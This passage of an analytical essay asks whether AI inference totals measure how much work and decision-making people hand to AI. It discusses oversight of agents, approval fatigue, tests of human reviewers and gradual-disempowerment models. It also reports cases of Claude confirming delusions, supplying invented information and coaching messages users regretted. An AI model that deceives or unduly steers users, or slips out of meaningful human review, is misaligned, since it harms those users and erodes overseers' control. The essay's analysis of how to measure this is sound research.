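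### OpenAI's account of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher in its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices developers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

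Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, notes that the median researcher was spending only $14 a day in late March, and concludes that a 40-fold rise in spending "bought three times the work-hours". However, the threefold figure is the ratio of agent time to human time in August (3.1), not the increase in agent time since March, and it covers the whole organisation rather than the median researcher. Agent time probably did grow more slowly than spending, but these figures don't show by how much.

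An agent-workday also measures only running time, so eight hours spent failing to fix a bug count as much as eight hours that finish a week of human work. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post about OpenAI's business, the company's finance chief repeats the 3.1 figure as evidence of what agents add (Friar, 2026). Friar also writes that the completed task is what matters to customers.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, excluding uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. People were still steering the agents, so much of this work was only partly delegated. Tunguz counts the interventions as defects and calculates that agents wasted half their time, even though the tasks succeeded.

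The drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues is better evidence that agents were doing useful work, because padding wouldn't cause it. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had more computing power by then. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind these metrics because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

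### Output that nobody records

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues the opposite, that AI may be producing a great deal that official statistics miss. If a company stops paying an outside firm $10,000 for a personnel service and does the same work itself with $10 of tokens, gross domestic product (GDP) falls by $9,990, because it counts mainly what people pay for. SemiAnalysis calls this "substitution dark output". It uses "new dark output" for work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2.

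Service output is especially easy to mismeasure because services have no natural unit. There is no standard unit of legal advice, for example, so statisticians estimate its quantity from what clients spend and a price index. If AI writes the simplest wills for 50 cents, those wills drop out of lawyers' receipts. Lawyers' remaining work is harder and costs more on average, so the statistics can show higher prices and less output even when people are getting more wills written.

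It is plausible that official statistics miss some of what AI produces, and they have missed large amounts of output before. In 2013 American statisticians began counting research and other intellectual property as investment, which added about $3.6 trillion to recorded production for the 1990s. But nobody knows how much AI output is missing. SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could plausibly take over or substantially speed up tasks costing about $1.5 trillion in labour. It says that this figure measures exposed labour, not missing output, and that most of its evidence so far shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. SemiAnalysis also sells the research behind the estimate, so it has some interest in the problem seeming large.

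SemiAnalysis's evidence for new dark output is even weaker. It cites an Anthropic report from March 2026 in which computing and mathematics accounted for 37% of tokens. Yet software investment was contributing no more to GDP growth than its earlier trend would suggest. This pattern could reflect either unrecorded output or waste.

Dark output can explain only part of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found. Falling prices can't explain the flat use of new apps, because the researchers counted ratings and downloads rather than money. Unrecorded internal software could explain part of the gap between code and releases. For example, a small program that an agent writes to reconcile a company's invoices may save hours every week but never appear in an app store.

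A measure of delegation needs to distinguish tokens that take over no one's work from tokens that do work GDP doesn't record. Two agents chatting all day at Meta have taken over no one's work. A family that pays a few cents to have AI write a will has delegated something important. Discounting tokens that leave no trace in GDP would exclude both.

### How to tell waste from unmeasured output

The closing of a leaderboard is a natural experiment. If token use at Amazon fell after May while engineers kept shipping as much working software, the drop would give a rough estimate of how much of the earlier use was padding. Amazon presumably has the records to check this, but the comparison is complicated by other policy changes at the company around the same time and by new models arriving every few months.

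Spending limits could provide stronger evidence of what extra tokens achieve. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has capped what its engineers can spend on AI tools. If a company set caps at random, it could compare teams with one budget to teams with twice as much. Besides sales and releases, it would need to measure things like how long customers wait for a fix, or the trial would miss the same output that official statistics miss. The Miami Herald reports that Uber's chief operating officer said the company found no clear link between AI spending and product delivery, but without a comparison between similar teams, that doesn't establish that the spending was wasted.

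Auditors could also take a random sample of agent tasks and find out what happened to the results. If no person or program has opened a report after a month, it was probably waste, though a report can be opened and still not be useful. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained of "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that create extra work for the colleagues who review them. The audit would have to count that review time against the benefits of the task.

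Statisticians would have to measure the quantity of output rather than spending to detect substitution dark output. If AI is replacing lawyers for simple wills, spending on lawyers should fall while the number of valid wills stays the same or rises. If the tokens are being wasted, both should stay about the same. SemiAnalysis instead looks at occupations exposed to AI, where employment is falling relative to the rest of the economy and average wages are rising. That fits its theory, because average pay rises when junior staff leave, but an ordinary hiring slump that hit junior staff hardest would have the same effect.

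New dark output is the hardest to verify because it has no earlier count to compare with. Researchers could offer people money to give up an AI service for a month, and the smallest amount they accept would indicate what the service is worth to them. This method would work better for a person organising her own email than for an employee whose boss monitors a leaderboard of AI use.

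## Whether AI assists a person or decides in their place

Even if every token did useful work, the total would not show the share of work done without a person deciding, which is the last factor in the identity. Suppose a city housing office spends 2,000 tokens on each application for a flat. Those tokens could produce advice for a caseworker, a draft reply that she rewrites, unsupervised data entry, or a refusal that the model sends out itself. The total is the same in each case, but only in the last does the model decide the application.

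To tell whether AI assisted a person or decided in their place, researchers need to know what the person asked for and what they did with the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have studied what people ask for by using models to sort large numbers of conversations. What people do with the answers is much harder to study, because most of it happens outside the conversation.

### Sorting conversations into help and delegation

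Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, sorts conversations into five patterns. Three count as augmentation because the user stays in control: learning about a subject, working on something back and forth, and having Claude check the user's work. The other two count as automation: the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or only reacts to results, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email.

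Anthropic's September 2025 report found that about half of use on Claude.ai, its chat service, followed the automation patterns in August 2025, compared with 77% of business use through the developer interface. The difference is unsurprising, since requests through that interface often have no person behind them to go back and forth with. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) used the data released with that report, about 1.9 million queries, and found lower figures, about 40% and 70%. Anthropic's figure for Claude.ai in January 2025 was 43%, so automation in chat between January and August either rose to about half or fell slightly to about 40%, depending on which August figure one uses. In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that by November 2025 augmentation was slightly ahead on Claude.ai, while automation still dominated the developer interface.

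The June edition, by Anthropic (2026), rates how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 for none to 5 for extreme, but gives no new overall split. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat or in Cowork, an agent for general office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. The split within chat could therefore hold steady while delegation grew, because people moved work to agents.

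The June edition also contains some of the best evidence that token use rises with delegation. The types of output on which users left more to Claude's judgment tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. For instance, building an app leaves a lot to Claude and takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation. But the scale measures how many choices a task leaves open, and a task such as designing a website can leave many choices to a model without giving it much authority over anyone.

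Higher token use can also mean that the person is doing more. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third, partly because users took 1.53 times as many turns. The link between tokens and the value of the work also has large exceptions. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks, where a mistake can injure someone, used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

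OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), used different categories. Models classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, and no one on the research team saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages were requests for information or advice ("Asking"), 40% were requests for a usable output, such as a text or some code ("Doing"), and 11% were "Expressing". Among messages about work, 56% were Doing. The data run only to mid-2025, so they largely predate the spread of agents.

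The categories Doing and Asking don't reliably separate delegation from assistance. Much of the writing people request at work counts as Doing, but is editing or criticism of their own text. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit her job, and does what it recommends, has left a much bigger decision to it than someone who has it tidy up a cover letter, though the first request is Asking and the second is Doing. The Economic Index has the same weakness, since a long back-and-forth about whether to leave a husband would probably count as augmentation even if the user then did what the AI recommended.

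### Personal decisions left to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked directly for this kind of deference in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. The last category, which they call "action distortion potential", is the closest to a delegated decision. In a mild case, the user asks for input on something minor and keeps the final say. In a moderate case, the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions. In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

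Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations. Severe action distortion potential was less common, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers point out that even at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

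The problem was most common in areas that made up a relatively small share of use. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Weighting conversations by tokens would probably give software an even larger share, because building an app takes more than 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation, according to the Economic Index.

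Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 50 instances, people had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Such regrets and similar signs of misaligned action appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret relying on it.

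Satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

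The researchers stress that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself. Patients often defer to doctors, and medicine has training and ethical rules to make that reasonably safe. A count of conversations in which people defer to AI would measure delegation, but judging whether it served them well would require separate evidence.

### How a classifying model errs

In all of these studies, a model reads each conversation and labels it using categories that the researchers define in a prompt. The researchers then see totals or summaries of groups of conversations. Sharma and colleagues first had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discard conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest.

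Both steps introduce errors. The screening missed a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. One classifier, designed to find users who treated Claude as their master, also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master.

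The effect of such errors on a published share follows from a simple formula:

**observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate**

The hit rate is the proportion of real cases the model finds, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of other conversations it wrongly flags. When a behaviour is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce most of the flagged cases. A rate of 0.076% is 76 flagged conversations in 100,000. If the model wrongly flagged 0.05% of the other conversations, about 50 of those 76 would be mistakes.

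For common categories such as Asking and Doing, vague definitions are a bigger problem than false alarms. According to a blog post on the ChatGPT study's methods, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers validated the classifiers on 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed. With a sample that small, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If people can't agree on whether a message asks for advice or for a finished product, there is no firm answer to check the model's label against.

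Trends are also hard to measure because companies replace their models every few months, and using a new model as the classifier can change the figures even if users behave as before. A statistics office could measure this effect by keeping a fixed sample of conversations and having both the old and the new model label it.

### How long agents run before somebody steps in

Logs from an agent's software need much less interpretation. They record when the agent started and stopped, and whether the user approved each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used these logs to study Claude Code. It measured turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

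The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. An average over all users would not have shown either change. Anthropic suggests that the figure declined partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

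Minutes are also an awkward measure of unsupervised work, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. Anthropic had recently released a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast. Counting the actions an agent takes between human inputs would avoid this problem.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users could also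 be interrupting more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic sees much less of the agents that other companies build on Claude. It had Claude judge a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are the individual actions an agent takes, such as running a program or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% in the simplest.

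Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that no person was involved, but it sometimes mistakenly concluded that one was, for instance because the agent was processing a message somebody had written. If it made this mistake in 20% of unsupervised calls and never missed a real person, the formula above would put true human involvement at 66% and the unsupervised share at 34%, up from 27%. Claude could also underestimate human involvement, because a customer may have staff check the results later, where Anthropic can't see them.

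A share of tool calls also differs from a share of decisions, because a coding agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times in the sample, while an agent that refuses one refund may count once.

These figures are from early 2026, and agents have spread a great deal since. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights another finding, that the agents spent more time waiting for a person than working. Employees were evidently still steering their agents, though they can't have been reading everything the agents wrote.

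Comparing token counts with reading time gives some information about oversight. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 19,000 tokens an hour, or 770,000 in a 40-hour week. If someone's agents write 7.7 million tokens in a week, that person can read at most a tenth of them. This calculation works only with output tokens, and it limits how much a person can read rather than how much they can control, because a programmer can test a program without reading every line. The limit would be more informative about oversight of letters, medical notes or case files, which can't be tested this way.

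### Decisions that take almost no computation

Even a perfect record of who decided what would have little effect on an inference total, because a consequential decision can take very little compute. A 30-second AI video takes about 1.2 million tokens at the rate discussed earlier for ByteDance, 40,000 tokens per second of video. A model that reads a loan application and writes a recommendation might use 2,000, so the video would add as much to the total as 600 loan reviews.

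In a hypothetical town, people make 100 such clips each day and banks have AI review 1,000 loans. The clips take 120 million tokens and the loans 2 million. If the banks doubled the number of loans that AI reviews, the town's total would rise by 1.6%, and making two fewer clips would more than offset the increase. If the banks instead stopped having staff check the AI's recommendations, the total wouldn't change, even though AI would now be making all of those loan decisions in place of people.

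Many automated decisions don't involve tokens. A traditional credit score is a weighted sum of facts about a person, such as missed payments and the age of their accounts. Calculating a score from 20 facts takes about 40 FLOP, so the 64 billion FLOP that Kimi K2.6 needs for a single token could score 1.6 billion people. Lenders can run these formulas on ordinary processors, so an estimate based on AI chips would also miss them. Lenders have used such formulas for decades, so a series that begins with chatbots would make it seem that people started leaving decisions to machines much later than they did.

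Token totals also leave out content ranking, which happens on a much larger scale. Facebook reported on its engineering blog in March 2019 that its AI models made more than 200 trillion predictions a day, or about 130,000 for each of its roughly 1.5 billion daily users. The figure is old, and it counts individual predictions, such as the chance that a particular person will click on a particular post, so a single recommendation can involve many predictions. Together, these predictions determine what people see, though each one has very little effect.

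Counting decisions instead of tokens would fix the problem in the loan example but create the opposite problem for ranking. If each prediction counted as a decision, Facebook's alone would far outnumber those of all the world's banks, courts and hospitals. A useful count would have to cover only defined kinds of decision, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or parole, and keep each kind separate. Ranking would need its own measure, perhaps the share of people's viewing time that goes to posts they didn't choose to follow.

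### Approval in name only

In many organisations the model only recommends and a person formally makes the decision, but that person may have no time to review the recommendation, or may have learned that the model is nearly always right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some of the experienced users who switched to automatic approval may therefore have given up very little checking. The logs would show their delegation rising when they switched, though most of it had happened earlier.

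In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people but doesn't lend to them. Whether a score is advice or a decision thus depends on how the lender uses it, though the computation is the same in both cases.

People usually judge human review by how often reviewers overrule the model, but a low rate is ambiguous. Reviewers who reject 1% of recommendations may be checking an excellent model carefully, or they may be barely looking. The test in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* could distinguish between these possibilities by sending reviewers cases that they ought to reject. Airport security services have long done something similar, inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see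 whether screeners notice.

A bank might plant two faulty loan recommendations among the 200 that a reviewer sees each day. One might approve an applicant whose payslips are obviously forged, and another might refuse someone because the model misread her income. The bank would withdraw the planted cases before any letter went out. If the reviewer caught 30 of the 40 cases planted over 20 working days, the detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. That interval is too wide to judge one employee fairly, but pooling the results of 50 reviewers would give a reasonably precise detection rate for the bank as a whole.

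The bank would also need to know how often reviewers reject sound recommendations, because someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. The difference between the two rejection rates measures how well reviewers distinguish errors from sound recommendations. If they reject 3% of both, their approval adds nothing, and it would be reasonable to count those decisions as the model's.

A commenter on the post argues that the test will mostly find the kinds of failure that are easy to specify in advance, and that oversight can also fail because of an institution's incentives. A reviewer may spot the error and stay silent for fear of liability, or report it to a manager who takes months to respond. People who know about the test may also be more careful than usual while it lasts. In addition, a planted case needs a right answer, which many important decisions don't have. Suppose a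 model consistently recommends one kind of job applicant over another when either would be a reasonable choice. No single recommendation is wrong, so a reviewer could pass every test while the model determined who got hired.

### What to record alongside the tokens

The invented figures below describe two lenders that would look identical in an inference total.

| Recorded over a month | Lender A | Lender B |
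|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 million | 20 million |
| Loan applications the model reviews | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average time a person spends on each | 6 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Recommendations that staff overrule | 8% | 0.5% |
| Planted errors that staff catch | 85% | 10% |

Lender A's staff spend 1,000 hours a month on review and Lender B's staff spend about 28, so treating both as "human in the loop" would be a mistake.

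For agents, the most useful measures to add would be the number of actions between human inputs, the share of actions that a person approves individually, and how often people interrupt. AI companies can already log these in their own products, so adding them would take little extra work. On their own, they reflect how people supervise agents more than what is at stake. For example, a coding agent may run for six hours on a hobby project, while a benefits agent might stop somebody's payments in one unsupervised step.

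The type of decision is therefore the most important field, and probably the hardest to fill in. It would have to record whether the output is advice or takes effect automatically, whether it concerns the user or someone else, and whether anyone can reverse it. Organisations that use AI would also have to report decisions made by scoring formulas and other models that produce no tokens. Separating video and images from text would be much easier, and would keep clips from outweighing everything else.

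These fields would be far more informative in combination than as separate averages. Anthropic found that 27% of tool calls had no apparent human involvement and 0.8% were irreversible, but with only those two figures, people could have overseen all of the irreversible actions or none of them. Anthropic's comparison of risk with autonomy comes closer to what is needed, and it showed that few groups of actions scored high on both. But it leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform, to protect their privacy, so it could miss a government agency that has just begun to let a model decide its cases.

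## Whether more inference means less human influence

People don't always lose influence over society when they delegate a decision to AI. If a government agency lets a model decide its cases, for example, voters can still elect people to change that policy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest argument that people would eventually lose their influence if they delegated on a large enough scale.

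### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to run, so they have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably cooperative whether or not anyone is steering. AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underestimate how much depends on their being needed, because they always have been.

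In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers' pay is about 60%. Shops sell the coffee people like because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because employers need their work. If AI does the work instead, most of that money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Strikes also put less pressure on employers when software can replace the strikers. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that don't, so managers may delegate even if they would rather not.

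Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what circulates, a harmful ideology could survive despite the damage it does to people.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by income tax wants its citizens to be productive, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-run state to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government with automated police that was funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens even less.

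Kulveit and colleagues argue that failing institutions can spread harm to healthy ones as easily as healthy ones can correct them. Companies that AI has made rich can lobby against limits on AI, much as tobacco companies spent decades shaping laws and public attitudes. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but the state no longer depends on them and they now depend on it for income.

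This is a plausible account of incentives, but it doesn't establish how strong they are. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state can remain accountable to its citizens after it stops needing most of their taxes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats gradual delegation as one possible route and notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

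### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of popular content created by people rather than AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

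Kulveit and colleagues' list of measures doesn't include inference or any other measure of computation. The closest item is AI's share of GDP. Much of AI's work happens inside companies that don't sell it, so statisticians would have to estimate its value, and inference volume would be an obvious place to start. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an open research question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

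### The best theoretical case for counting compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. He assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. He also separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, but it can grow while supplementary work stays fixed.

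Restrepo shows that compute eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose that by then it takes 10 units of compute to replace one worker. An extra worker frees 10 units for use elsewhere, so hiring her adds exactly as much output as buying 10 more units. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

**output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)**

where A is the output from one unit of compute. No employer will pay the worker more than the 10 units would cost, and competition between employers keeps her pay from falling below that. All workers together therefore earn A times the compute needed to replace them. Dividing their pay by output gives

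**labour's share of income = 1 ÷ (1 + R)**

where R is the economy's compute divided by the compute needed to replace all its workers. In other words, R is the ratio of AI work to human work, with both measured in compute. If people still do some supplementary work that companies haven't automated, they earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise companies would do so. The formula then gives an upper limit on labour's share.

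The ratio in the table starts at an invented value of 0.001 and grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow. The compute needed to replace a worker is held fixed.

| Years from start | Ratio of AI work to human work | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1.9 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3.8 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 5.6 | 1 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 10 | 9% |
| 9.4 | 100 | 1% |

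The ratio grows a hundredfold in the first 3.8 years and a hundredfold again in the next 3.8, but labour's share falls by only 9 percentage points in the first period and by 82 in the second. The strongest argument for an indicator based on compute is that the ratio rises steadily throughout, while labour's share alone would give little warning of the later fall.

The formula doesn't apply to today's economy, however. Labour's share of income starts near 100% in the model because it leaves out buildings, land and other capital, which already receive about 40% of American income. More importantly, the formula describes the long run, once AI can do all essential work. Until then, people and compute complement each other, and more compute can raise wages.

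The world's current place in the table is also very hard to estimate. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. The 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025 could perform at most about 3 × 10²² FLOP a second, as much as 3 million brains by the lower estimate. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, which would make the ratio about 0.001. But if all work took as little compute as the software tasks behind Epoch's digital-worker estimate, the ratio would be 60 to 3,600 times higher. Work as a whole almost certainly takes more, because Restrepo bases the compute needed to replace a worker on the most compute-intensive thing that worker does, and AI has so far taken on the easier tasks.

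A falling share also doesn't mean that workers become poorer. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because people could still produce as they did before. But workers do become less important to the economy. Restrepo points out that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas with AGI "we would not be missed". The model doesn't cover political influence, so anyone who infers a loss of influence from it also has to accept Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions serve people because they need them.

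### Scenarios in which labour keeps its share

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a wider range of outcomes because they don't assume that AI will ever be able to do everything. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs for each, and assume that machines can do tasks up to a maximum that grows exponentially over time. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

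All their simulations start with labour receiving 66% of income. In the "baseline AGI" scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages rise a little at first, then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and total pay grows almost as fast, so labour's share of income falls only slightly.

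Computing power grows exponentially both in the scenario where labour keeps its share of income and in the one where it loses nearly all of it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that the scenarios differ in how complex human tasks are. Inference volume doesn't measure that complexity, so a rising total is consistent with either scenario.

If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining ones. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give two thresholds for this rate, 9% and 18% a year. Below 9%, labour's share settles at a constant level. Above 18%, wages eventually stop growing and labour's share falls to zero. Between the two, wages grow forever but more slowly than the economy. For example, if machines take over 12% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow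 by 12% and output by 18%, so labour's share must approach zero even though people get a large raise every year. (The paper gives the limit as one, which contradicts its growth rates and is probably a slip.)

Societies could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their simulation, a government that slows automation to the rate that is best for wages can keep wages growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such limits would last, because the more they cost the economy, the more people gain by getting around them.

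In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham notes that the only chart of automation and wages in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the baseline AGI scenario. Nottingham was at first drawn to the idea that human tasks have no limit, but came to accept the economist Phil Trammell's objection that high wages are themselves a reason to automate. Korinek and Suh's model leaves this out because it sets the pace of automation in advance. If companies work hardest on automating the tasks that still pay people well, labour's share could fall even if new human tasks never run out.

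### Heavy use that leaves people with more influence

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by the Anthropic Institute, can be used to test how much it matters whether AI works alone or helps a worker. It models the American economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all tasks by then, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The scenario assumes that AI does 90% of those tasks on its own and helps a worker with the other 10%. If AI instead helped a worker with all of them and everything else stayed the same, the paper's equations would give a labour share of about 59%, even though AI would be involved in just as many tasks.

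AI can also strengthen people's influence over institutions. A tenant who couldn't afford a lawyer might use a model to contest an eviction, which adds to the token total and gives her more say over what happens to her. Kulveit and colleagues propose, as one remedy for lost human influence, developing AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations and politics too fast or complex for them to follow. If every citizen had one, inference would rise a great deal, and a measure that treated all inference as lost influence would count that rise as a further loss, even though the delegates were meant to preserve people's influence.

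*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests asking whether people can predict and control what a system does. Someone with a remote control for the universe but no idea what the buttons do isn't very powerful. It also compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with one who prompts a model repeatedly and picks the best result. The second may use far more tokens and have less control over the picture. Researchers could test this by asking people to describe what they want before they start and having others judge how closely the result matches.

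People may also lose influence collectively even when each of them benefits from using AI. A job applicant who uses AI gets a better application letter. If all applicants do the same and employers use AI to read the letters, models do most of the communication on both sides of the labour market. Sharma and colleagues studied what they call situational disempowerment, which concerns a person's own circumstances, so their method wouldn't detect this collective loss.

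### Losing influence while inference stays flat

The formula for labour's share leaves out who owns the compute. At a ratio of 9, labour receives 10% of income and the owners of compute receive 90%. If every citizen owned an equal part of the compute, citizens would still receive all the income. If one family owned it, almost everyone else would live on the 10%. A single sale could transfer ownership from the citizens to the family without changing the number of tokens. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income from these gains or treating compute as a public resource, like land.

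Ownership might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have often seized property, and cite an argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Equal shares in AI companies would be worth little if they carried no votes or a government could cancel them.

Changes in the law can also reduce human influence without any increase in inference. Suppose a legislature abolishes the right to have a person review a refused benefit claim. The next day, the model processes the same claims using the same number of tokens, but claimants have lost their only way to challenge a refusal. Rentier states show that governments can become less dependent on their citizens without using any AI.

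### Could AI replace people without much inference?

The best reply to these objections is that AI can't replace human work on a large scale without a lot of inference. An economy in which machines do most of the work has to keep those machines running. High inference volume would then be a necessary sign of this kind of disempowerment, even if volume also rises for harmless reasons.

How much inference AI would need to take over human work is very uncertain. Suppose AI did as much work each day as 100 million people. At the rates Epoch used for software tasks, this would take between 8 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day. The chips running at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day at full speed. At a more realistic 5 to 30% of that speed, the work would need from 1% of those chips to 3.6 times as many as existed. If the low figure is right, AI could do this much work without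 any new data centres.

Efficiency gains weaken the reply further. If the compute needed for a task falls tenfold while AI takes on ten times as much work, total compute doesn't change. In Restrepo's model the ratio of AI work to human work would still rise tenfold, because replacing a worker would take a tenth as much compute. Starting from a ratio of 0.1, labour's share would fall from 91% to 50% while total compute stayed the same. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, though nobody knows when. After that, any further replacement would increase total compute.

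Token totals have so far kept growing despite such gains, but they might stop growing in an occupation that AI has already taken over. Once models do all of a country's routine translation, there is little more to translate, and each improvement lowers the number of tokens needed. Inference for translation would then fall even though the translators were still out of work.

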